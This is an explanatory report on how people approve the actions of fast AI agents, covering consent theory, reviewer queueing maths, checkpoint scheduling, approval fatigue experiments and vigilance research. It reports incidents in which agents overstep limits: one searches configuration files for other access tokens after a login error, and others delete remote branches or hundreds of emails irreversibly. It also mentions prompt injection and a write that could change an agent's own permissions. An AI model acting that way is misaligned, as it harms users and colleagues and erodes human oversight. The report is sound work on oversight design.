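# Human consent to the actions of fast AI agents: case-by-case approval and its alternatives

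## What it means to approve an agent's actions one by one

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. An action is one step with an effect outside the model, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. There is no settled definition of an agent, as Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, noted in its response to a US government consultation on agent security. Its own working definition is similar to the one used here, describing a system that determines what actions to take and then takes them in pursuit of a user's goal. Unlike traditional software, which mostly follows steps that a developer wrote in advance, an agent chooses its steps as it works, so the principal hands over a goal without knowing which actions will follow.

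Consent is agreement that makes an otherwise impermissible act permissible. An agent usually obtains it from its principal through case-by-case approval, in which the agent pauses before an action and proceeds only if a person approves it. This suits one agent working at a pace a person can follow. Agents now act faster than that, and many run in parallel, which raises the questions of what could replace individual approval and how much the person would still decide.

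### A coding session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test in her project fails and fix the problem. The agent opens the test file and two source files and searches the project for the name of a function. These steps don't change anything, so no prompt appears. Then the agent proposes an edit to one of the source files. Execution stops until she responds to a prompt showing the edit, and she allows it. The agent asks to run the tests, and she allows that too. The test still fails because a library is out of date, so the agent proposes a command that would upgrade the library for every project on her machine. She refuses, and the agent has to look for another solution.

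Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked roughly like this by default in spring 2026. It asked for approval before it ran commands or modified files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system with three levels, in which agents run scientific workflows. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them, while at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. At the middle level, "approve", the agent can read logs and documentation and edit files inside the user's workflow and data directories without asking. It must ask before it submits a workflow or writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. The designers added the rule about location after trying the system out, because a write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions.

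Even under case-by-case approval, the person does not see every action, because somebody has already decided which kinds of action need approval.

### Three jobs in one click

The developer's yes or no does three jobs, and they can come apart.

One thing approval does is authorise the action. An agent may fully understand its goal and still go beyond what the principal would permit. In a case Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The search might well have worked, but the agent didn't have permission to do it, since the tokens could have belonged to another task. Anthropic's automated action reviewer applies the same principle. The user's messages establish what the agent may do, and anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says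 otherwise.

Approval can also catch errors, where the agent has the authority to act but gets the facts wrong. It might mistake a database that other people depend on for a test copy, or follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page. A person who knows the context may notice the mistake.

The last purpose of approval is to show the principal how the agent has interpreted an instruction while the principal can still correct it. The clearest example is another case from Anthropic's log. A branch is a named line of work within a software project, and copies can exist on the developer's own machine (local) and on a server that a team shares (remote). A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the ones to delete, and issued the delete command. As Anthropic points out, the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible,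 and the user may have meant only the local branches.

The instruction fits both readings, and no component malfunctioned. Rereading the instruction would not have exposed the difference, but reading the delete command would have, because it includes the server's name. A developer who sees that command in an approval prompt learns how the agent interpreted her instruction in time to object. Anthropic does not say whether anyone saw a prompt before the deletion, so the case illustrates what a prompt can reveal, but not how often prompts prevent such mistakes.

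Anthropic gives a similar example in its filing. A user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", and the agent deletes everything in either group when the user meant only the messages in both. If the mailbox holds 400 messages from that month and 300 from that person, with 25 in common, the user expects to lose 25 messages but loses 675. The agent's reading is arguably the grammatically correct one. Parsing the sentence more carefully would therefore not settle what the user wanted, but a confirmation screen showing the figure of 675 probably would.

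The agent learns very little of this from a bare yes or no. When the developer refused the library upgrade, she may have objected to changing the whole machine, to upgrading the library at all, or to the agent's diagnosis of the fault. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer such requests. They conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Their evidence is self-reported, but the distinctions don't depend on the numbers.

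### What consent requires

Philosophers have worked out the idea of consent most fully for medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes one party as consenting to another's doing something to them "under a certain description". A patient who agrees to a physician's touch as part of a cancer examination has agreed to it only as that. The consent is informed when a person with the capacity to decide receives full disclosure, understands it and agrees voluntarily. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a paper in moral philosophy, explains that understanding is required because consent permits acts that would otherwise violate a person's rights, and a person who does not understand what she is authorising has not given valid permission.

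European data-protection law has much the same requirements. According to the National Law Review, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The European regulators' 2020 guidelines, as reported by JD Supra, treat consent as free only if the person has a genuine choice. These rules also offer a way to judge the approval click, though legislators did not write them for commands on a developer's machine. The person should know what she is agreeing to, be free to refuse, and be shown an act specific enough to agree to.

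The click most plainly falls short on knowledge, because approval prompts tend to show commands but not their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A developer who approves it has consented to the act only under the description "run the setup script". Of the 290 reports the paper analyses, 31 involve uninformative approvals of this kind. Describing the command more clearly would not always help, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, whether deleting the branches does harm depends on who else is still working on them.

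The case is weaker on freedom to refuse. Nobody forces the developer to click yes, but if she refuses, the work waits and another request soon follows. Salerno and colleagues list time pressure among the factors that determine how closely practitioners look. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had switched to a mode that allows every action without asking, which *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session. This inconvenience is not coercion, but a principal who can choose only between constant interruption and no check at all has less of a choice than is envisaged in the law on personal data.

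A person can give specific consent to each command an agent runs without ever agreeing to what the commands do together. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how one high-level task can set off many smaller actions across several services and other agents, including retries and fallbacks. The paper also notes that some of the effects fall on people who never dealt with the agent. No prompt to the user can solve that problem. If colleagues still needed the remote branches, the user's approval could not have stood in for theirs.

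Some philosophers require less for valid consent. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person has not understood everything the other side should disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related view, on which what often matters is whether a person had the opportunity to choose well, not how well she chose. By this standard, a patient who ignores a clear explanation is to blame for what she missed, and a developer who clicks through readable prompts has authorised what follows and has little ground to complain about it.

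That seems right about authorising, provided the prompt showed what the action would do, which "python3 setup.py" does not. But approving a prompt without reading it doesn't do the other two jobs, catching errors and correcting the agent's misreading of its instruction. The opportunity to choose may settle who is responsible for the lost branches, but it doesn't prevent their loss.

### Why it became the default

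Developers of agents have made human confirmation a standard safeguard. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a filing to the US consultation from the AI company Perplexity, counts it among the most mature defences, together with fixed lists of permitted tools. The filing's account of how language models work suggests why. The user's instructions and the contents of a web page reach the model as a single stream of text. The model is trained to give some parts of that stream more authority than others, but nothing in its architecture enforces the ranking, so it can follow an instruction planted in the page. The surrounding software imposes the pause for confirmation, so the pause occurs even when the model has been misled.

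Case-by-case approval also means that the principal doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. Li and colleagues consider it an open challenge to specify in advance every legitimate course that an open-ended system might take, because agents put their workflows together as they go. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also notes that a permission granted beforehand may not fit the situation in which the agent later relies on it. With case-by-case approval, the principal judges a single command, with its actual target, when the agent asks to run it.

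Case-by-case approval also lets the user decide before any harm occurs. This matters most when nobody can undo the action. Anthropic gives deleting a production database and messaging a large distribution list as examples where a pause may be worth the friction. The company has also built an automated replacement for the human approver, but concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully review every action before approving it.

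### The difficulty on record

In May 2026 an international meeting in Singapore produced a consensus document on AI safety research, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents states that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of action, it becomes impossible for people to approve each one. The contributors recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. They also find, citing the industry's own evidence, that approval of each action is already under strain.

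Part of that evidence comes from a consultation that NIST, the US standards agency, opened in January 2026 for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Perplexity and Anthropic both warned of approval fatigue, in which people check requests less carefully as they answer many similar ones. The Singapore contributors say the two companies see this as a core vulnerability, which somewhat overstates what the companies wrote. Li and colleagues say that frequent prompts may lead users to approve without careful review. Anthropic says that "consent fatigue" is a risk in sessions with hundreds of actions, but still calls approval of single actions an important backstop. *Summary Analysis of Responses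 to the Request for Information*, the official digest by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), records wide agreement on the more general point that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting to agents.

These companies sell agents, and fewer interruptions make an agent more attractive to buy. Anthropic makes much the same point when it says that if every action needs approval, the person might as well do the task directly. In their filings, Anthropic and Perplexity both look for ways to ask for approval less often, but neither proposes abolishing the prompt.

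Other forms of oversight could cover the actions a person doesn't approve one by one. The person could grant a standing delegation, which covers a class of future actions until it expires or they revoke it. They could also consent to rules that sort actions in advance, or have a second model approve actions in their place. A budget could cap what the agent may spend or change before it must stop and ask. People could also review a sample of the agent's actions.

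## How many decisions one person can review

If an agent takes 20 actions an hour and a developer spends half a minute reviewing each, she spends ten minutes of every hour on approvals. Each additional agent working at that rate adds another ten minutes. A company with 50 such agents would have 1,000 actions to review every hour, or 8,000 in an eight-hour day.

How many people the company needs to approve those actions depends on how long a decision takes and on the escalation rate, which is the share of actions that go to a person for a decision:

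reviewers needed = actions per hour × escalation rate × seconds per decision ÷ 3,600

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a user study in which the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a bare prompt and 33.2 seconds when the prompt linked the action's effect to the evidence for it. At those speeds, the example fleet needs the following numbers of full-time reviewers.

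| Escalation rate | Requests an hour | Reviewers, bare prompt | Reviewers, linked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

These figures are probably too low. The formula requires the mean decision time, but the figures use the median, which barely reflects the few decisions that take very long. Each participant also made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, whereas a person who reviewed a tenth of the fleet's actions would make 800 a day. The bare prompt halves the staff needed, but participants who saw it approved more of the unsafe requests.

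If the company has too few reviewers, its agents slow down to the reviewers' pace. One person who takes 33.2 seconds over each decision can answer 108 requests an hour. If every action is escalated, that person can keep five agents running at their full speed of 20 actions an hour. Each agent could take only about two actions an hour if the same person had to review all 50.

### Why a reviewer needs idle time

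At a 10% escalation rate, with evidence, the fleet needs 0.92 of a reviewer. One person could do the job with almost five minutes an hour to spare if a request arrived exactly every 36 seconds and every decision took exactly 33.2 seconds. In practice, several requests may arrive together after a quiet spell, and the reviewer can't use the quiet spell to work ahead.

The simplest standard model of this situation is the M/M/1 queue. It has one server (here, the reviewer), requests that arrive at random and independently of one another, and service times that also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. The average time between a request and its answer is

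time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The reviewer can handle 108.4 requests an hour. When 100 arrive each hour, the difference is 8.4, so the average request takes 1/8.4 of an hour, or about seven minutes. When 50 arrive, the difference is 58.4 and the average request takes about one minute. Halving the load therefore cuts the average delay by a factor of about seven. At the higher load, one request in 20 takes more than 21 minutes.

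An agent in the example fleet normally acts every three minutes, so it misses two actions during a seven-minute pause. At any moment about 12 requests are open. If each request paused a different agent, nearly a quarter of the fleet would be idle.

The queue would actually be shorter, because an agent that stops to wait for approval sends no new requests. A model that accounts for this gives an average delay of 2.6 minutes, with four agents waiting at any moment and the fleet completing about 920 actions an hour instead of 1,000. The seven-minute figure applies to agents that do other work while they wait and keep sending requests.

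The seven-minute figure depends on other assumptions too. It would fall to about four minutes if every decision took exactly 33.2 seconds. It would rise if the agents all started work at nine in the morning and sent their requests in bursts, or if the reviewer took breaks, which the model leaves out. The average decision time matters most. At 100 requests an hour, one reviewer can keep up only if decisions take less than 36 seconds on average, which is less than three seconds above the median in the study. If they take longer and requests keep arriving at the same rate, the queue grows without limit.

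A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average from seven minutes to about 42 seconds. Each reviewer would be idle slightly more than half the time. The prompt answers depend on that idle time, though an employer may see it as waste.

### Choosing when to ask

Another way to shorten the queue is to ask for approval less often, at well-chosen moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this as a scheduling problem. They tried nine agents that operate websites and other software, and found that most ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result. They then watched eight people supervise such agents on tasks like booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet.

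The participants mostly followed the same cycle. They compared the final result with what they had asked for (confirm). If it was wrong, they read the log from the beginning to the first bad step (diagnose). They told the agent how to fix that step (correct) and waited while it repeated the work from there (redo). Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check, but one participant did not want to check every step either.

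The model looks for the checkpoints that minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish from there is

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D + K + R + V(m − 1)]

with the sum running over every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time the user takes to confirm the result at step j. P is the probability that all the steps since i are correct, which is the product of their separate probabilities, and V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step j. The sum covers the cases where something went wrong. F(m) is the probability that step m was the first to fail. The user then spends D finding the error and K explaining the correction, the agent spends R redoing steps m to j, and the process starts again from the last good step, m − 1. V(i) is the smallest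 value of T(i, j) over all the places where the next check could go. Each value depends on values later in the task, so the algorithm begins at the last step and works backwards.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task. The agent's chances of getting each step right are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing take one unit of time each. They leave out correction time because the user has to correct every error no matter when it is found. When only step 5 remains, the user spends one unit confirming it. If it is wrong, which has a 0.15 chance, diagnosing and redoing it takes two more units, and the user has to confirm it again. The expected time T is therefore given by T = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + T), which is about 1.5 units. From a verified step 3, the agent can either stop for a check after step 4 or run on to the end. The expected time is about 3.0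 units with the check and 2.4 without it, so running on is faster on average.

For this task, Zhou and colleagues print a schedule that starts from a verified first step and has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. With the stated costs, however, their equation gives a lower cost for going straight from step 2 to the end (3.2 units) than for following the printed schedule (3.7). The printed schedule therefore illustrates the method but is not an exact solution.

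They tested the approach on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents as they filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

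The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every run in the timed comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and the extra checks would only add time to those. The study also compared intermediate checks with a check at the end, so it does not measure how much time people would save by giving up approval of every action. A simulation in the paper suggests they would save some. As the researchers increased the share of steps that became checkpoints, total time fell from a high level to a minimum, then rose again as the agent came close to stopping at every step.

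The model also assumes that a user who checks a step always judges it correctly. In 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants, the user failed to identify an error.

The model's biggest limitation for consent is that it counts only time. It measures an error by the time needed to find it, correct it and redo the work, which assumes that the work can always be redone. That assumption fails if, for example, an agent deletes a team's only copy of a file. The problem gets worse as agents become more reliable, because the model then schedules fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got each one right 70% of the time or less, but only a single check at the end when the agent was right 99% of the time. A user who followed the 99% schedule would learn of a rare, irreversible mistake only after it had happened. Zhou and colleagues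 acknowledge the problem and propose that future versions include factors such as money and risk. They also suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Volumes in practice

Anthropic already runs far more agents than the example fleet has. In August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions that month. That is roughly 45 per agent per hour, more than twice the example fleet's rate, though what Anthropic counts as a decision may differ from what this report counts as an action.

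At 33.2 seconds each, a billion approvals would take 9.2 million hours, which is a month's work for more than 57,000 people. Anthropic instead uses an automated monitor to check every action before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. A separate system examines the records afterwards and picks out about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. At 33.2 seconds each, one person could review all the decisions blocked in August in just under 200 hours. Staffing limits rule out human approval of every action at this scale, but they don't explain why people see only about 50 cases a week.

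Software teams offer the best record of what happens when output grows beyond what reviewers can handle. Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can examine before they are added to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

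The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and late in the period the company began to let some changes through on automated approval. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment held steady at about half. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

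Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but point out that such measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. They studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using it. A pull request may also contain the result of hundreds of actions, all of which the agent has taken by the time a reviewer sees it. The company's reviewers therefore fell behind even though they had far fewer decisions to make than case-by-case approval would require.

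Evidence from other organisations is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that share stayed level. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared once the analysis controlled for who submitted them. Among contributors who operated fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools came into use, so the agents can't explain all of the difference. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. The Decoder reports that human code review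 has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Human review also makes up much of the cost of running an agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for business leaders from mid-2026, puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an agent that does customer-service work in a bank. Model usage fees make up another 20 to 25%. These shares leave out fixed costs such as infrastructure, and the model costs much more for tasks like writing code. McKinsey doesn't explain how it made the estimate, and it sells advice on this kind of project.

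Even so, the figures give an idea of what fuller review would cost. For agents that take on new banking customers, McKinsey expects specialists to review 10 to 20% of runs. If the same cost shares apply to these agents and oversight costs rise in proportion to the number of runs reviewed, reviewing every run would multiply variable costs by four to eight. A run is a complete piece of work, so approving each action within it would cost even more.

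### Where case-by-case approval keeps pace

Case-by-case approval is still practical when there are few actions to approve. An agent that prepares 30 supplier payments a day sends its reviewer about four requests an hour. She can spend five minutes checking the invoice and bank details for each one and finish in two and a half hours. At the same five minutes each, the example fleet's 8,000 daily actions would require 83 full-time reviewers.

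Whether a review is worth the time depends on the stakes. Suppose that one in 100 of the database changes an agent proposes would destroy data that takes 40 hours to restore. The expected loss from each unreviewed change is then 24 minutes, which easily justifies half a minute of a reviewer's attention and even making the agent wait seven minutes. If the same mistake took five minutes to undo, the expected loss would be three seconds, and a review would take more time than it saved even if the reviewer caught every error.

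Case-by-case approval also works better when the task is slow. An agent that acts every three minutes loses most of its speed if it has to wait seven minutes for approval before each action. The same wait before a six-hour scientific computation adds about 2% to the total time, and it gives the researcher a chance to notice that the agent has chosen the wrong dataset.

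## What repeated approval does to attention

Someone who has already approved 50 requests may barely read the next one, so a company can hire enough people to answer every request and still get little protection. The most direct measurement of this approval fatigue comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026.

### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with auto mode, a setting in which a classifier (a second model) checks each action in place of the user. A research vendor recruited and paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they answered permission prompts while working in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving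 it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
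| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the example fleet, a person who reviews a tenth of the actions answers 100 requests an hour and would reach the fiftieth after half an hour.

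Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most subscribers. It has not listed the commands it used in the study or said how many harmless requests the testers refused or the classifier blocked. The missing counts of harmless requests matter because a reviewer who refused everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

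The testers' situation may have biased the result in either direction. They were not working on their own code, and a developer whose own files were at risk would probably look harder at a command to delete them. But people may also take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated.

The overall figure of 13.6% has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain. Each tester saw a single dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following the same people over time. Testers who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the experimenters chose when to swap in the dangerous command, or how many testers had answered 50 prompts before it appeared.

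Some evidence from real work is consistent with this. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

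In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claim that auto mode stops instructions planted by attackers.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

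Before the experiment, the usual evidence for approval fatigue was the share of requests that users approve. The blog gu-log (2026) cites Anthropic's spring figure of 93% and concludes that the security review is "theater". By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

Neither number says much without the share of requests that deserved a refusal. If b is the share of requests that are harmful, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, then

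approval rate = 1 − b × c − (1 − b) × f

Reviewers with the same approval rate can catch very different shares of harmful requests. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse exactly those and approve 99%. A reviewer who catches every harmful request but also refuses 2% of the harmless ones, perhaps because she prefers another approach, would approve about 97%. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only 3% of the harmful ones.

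The rise from 93% to 97% is equally ambiguous, since users may have become less careful or the agent may have started to make better proposals. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. Its somewhat better evidence is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. This shows that many people don't think the prompts are worth answering, but not how carefully the others answer them.

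Planting harmful commands made it possible to measure a catch rate, because it was known which requests were harmful. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts of all kinds, and testers deep into a session refused only about 5% of clearly dangerous ones. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but it suggests that the danger of a command had little influence on testers' decisions late in a session.

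### Habituation

Habituation is one reason people stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts. *When information security depends on font size*, following earlier work, defines it as a "decreased response to repeated stimulation". *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* explains that habituation is a form of learning, distinct from tired eyes or hands. Even a well-rested developer can therefore ignore a prompt because she has learned that such prompts don't matter.

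In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) studied habituation with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity. Habituation appears in the scans as repetition suppression, a weaker neural response when the same stimulus appears again. The researchers describe evidence of habituation to security warnings in both brain activity and behaviour.

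*When information security depends on font size* reports that habituation can also spread to warnings a person has never seen, if they look like familiar ones. This is a particular problem for approval prompts. A browser warning appears only when the software has found something suspicious, but an agent that asks before every command shows the same box for a harmless test and for a deletion, so the user's habits form mostly on the harmless cases.

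Designers have tried to slow habituation by changing how a warning looks each time it appears. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* reviews several such methods. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found in two laboratory experiments that fraud warnings made people take longer over mobile payments, which suggests that a well-designed warning can interrupt a habit. The delay was longest for medium-risk payments and shorter for high-risk ones, and people who take longer may still miss the fraud.

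### Vigilance

Attention can also decline when a person spends a long time watching for something rare. During the Second World War, British radar operators on patrol missed German submarines more often as their watch went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test Mackworth designed. Participants watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step per second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. This happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 movements.

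Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Detection dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, except among those who took the break, who recovered fully. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the National Academies Press, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more gradually after that. The chapter adds that in later studies the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

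Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. He told one group to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. Another group received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detection improved sharply. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, attributes the improvement to the interruption and reports that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Feedback on their performance did help.

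Psychologists still disagree about what changes as a person keeps watch. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity (how well the person can tell signals from everything else) and the criterion (how much evidence the person demands before reporting a signal). According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, many studies found that sensitivity stayed steady while people's criterion became stricter, perhaps because they learned how rare the signals were.

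This change can be rational. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should refuse a request when

likelihood ratio > (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose that harmful requests look on average two standard deviations more suspicious than harmless ones, that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and that rejecting a harmless request is as bad as approving a harmful one. If half of all requests are harmful, the best cutoff for rejecting requests catches 84% of the harmful ones. If only 1% are harmful, the best cutoff catches about 10% of them, even though the reviewer is just as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

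The 84% catch rate becomes the best choice again if a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, as it might be when an agent is about to delete a production database. But the reviewer would also refuse about one harmless request in six. Few developers would put up with that, so the reviewer is under steady pressure to be lenient.

Other studies did find a loss of sensitivity, and *The vigilance decrement* also raises the possibility that people stop looking for a while. Making refusals easier could help a reviewer whose criterion for refusing has become too strict, but it would not help one who has stopped reading.

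### Rare targets

Mackworth's participants had to watch continuously for a brief signal, whereas an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Visual search experiments are a closer comparison. People in them look at one picture after another and decide whether each contains a target.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, somewhat like luggage in an airport scanner. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep correctly answering "no" start to give up each search sooner.

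Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff tested another explanation, that people notice the target but only after pressing the wrong key. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 displays for a tool. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
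| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before the corrections, the second group had missed about as many rare tools as the first (27%). They had evidently seen many of the tools they failed to report. An agent usually acts as soon as the user clicks yes, so the user has no time to reconsider. If the same kind of error occurs with approval prompts, a delay of a few seconds with a cancel button would prevent some of the harm.

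Later researchers have found the effect harder to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to remove it, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection of rare ones, and they also produced more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

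The effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The rarity of each kind of target also seems to matter. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of agent actions may likewise recognise a familiar kind of mistake and miss one that comes up once a year.

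Rarity does not fully explain the results with planted commands. People in the search experiments missed about 30% of rare targets, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The searchers knew they were looking for a tool, but nobody had told the testers to look for dangerous commands, and judging a command takes more knowledge than recognising a hammer. The testers may also have brought the habit of clicking yes from earlier work. Fatigue during the session accounts for only a small part of the failure, since the share of dangerous commands missed rose only to about 95% after 50 prompts.

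### A simulated reviewer who tires

If every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, an agent that asks about everything could be less safe than one that asks about some things. The independent researcher Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions of a coding agent, which he had labelled by hand as safe, in need of approval, or to be blocked. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous one is

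r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, and then the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request. It is 60% at request 45 and reaches its floor of 20% at request 65.

If the guard's escalation threshold is high, more dangerous actions go ahead unseen, but if it is low, more of them reach a tired reviewer who may approve them. Turan tried different thresholds and found that the least danger got through at a middle escalation rate.

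| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

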